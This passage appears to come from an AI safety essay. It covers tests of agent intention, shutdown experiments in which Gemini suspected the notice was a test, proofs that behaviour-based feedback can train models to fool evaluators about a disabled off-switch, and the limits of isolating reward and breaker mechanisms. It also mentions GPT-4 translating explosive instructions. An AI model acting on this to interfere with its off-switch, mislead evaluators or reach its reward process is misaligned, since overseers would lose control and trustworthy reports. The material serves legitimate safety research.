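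An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. The same criterion applies to instrumental control incentives, but those concern optimal policies, while intention concerns the agent's reasons for the policy it actually follows.

Researchers test whether an agent intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. In CoinRun, the first agent kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user medical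 help.

The test reliably reveals an agent's reasons only if the agent always adapts optimally and never changes its behaviour without gaining from the change. It is unclear how well language models meet these conditions. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to know already how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. A simpler explanation is that the user's claim alerted it to what the instructions were for.

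An off-switch test could mislead in the same way, because telling a model that nobody can shut it down may also reveal that it is being tested. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle.

Developers could also ask the model whether it has interfered with its off-switch. Friedl and colleagues prove that developers cannot be certain of training a model to answer honestly if their feedback depends only on its behaviour. The model may instead learn to give the answer that its evaluator would judge correct. That answer matches the honest one unless the evaluator has missed something the model knows, such as that the switch has been disabled but still appears to work.

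If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, the outcome is worse, because every agent that does perfectly in training will learn to reproduce them. The theorems don't show that honest models are unlikely, and they don't cover feedback based on a model's internal workings, which Friedl's team suggests exploring. But they give operators a reason to check an off-switch directly instead of relying on the model's output.

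### The dispute over isolation

Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely as agents become more capable. The break-ins to the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network support their view with respect to ordinary computer security.

A proof of isolation covers every possible program, so it doesn't become weaker as agents improve. To get around it, a more capable agent would have to find a place where the machine differs from the model in the proof. Thompson's circuit shows that even an unplanned search can find such places. AI may help defenders by making software proofs easier to produce, but those proofs will still depend on assumptions about hardware and operators.

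Changing the agent's objective does not remove the need for isolation. Several of Everitt and colleagues' results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and Farquhar and colleagues' method needs it to be stable under side effects. Isolation makes both assumptions more reasonable. In BoMAI, the diagram has no path through the outside world because of the walls.

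Isolation also works without knowledge of the agent's goal. If training has produced a goal that nobody intended, an analysis of the intended goal may be worthless, but a breaker that the agent cannot reach will still cut the power. Isolation is therefore worth keeping despite the doubts about it, as long as it isn't the only safeguard.

Sealing off a whole agent, as in BoMAI's room, prevents it from doing most of the work people want from AI agents. If engineers isolate only the breaker or the scoring program, the agent can keep its tools.

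The breaker is easier to isolate than the scoring program. It needs no information from the agent, so engineers can try to remove every link between the two. The person who decides when to use the breaker still has to know what the agent is doing. A scoring program has to examine the agent's work, so at least one path must remain from the agent's actions to its reward, however well engineers protect the program.
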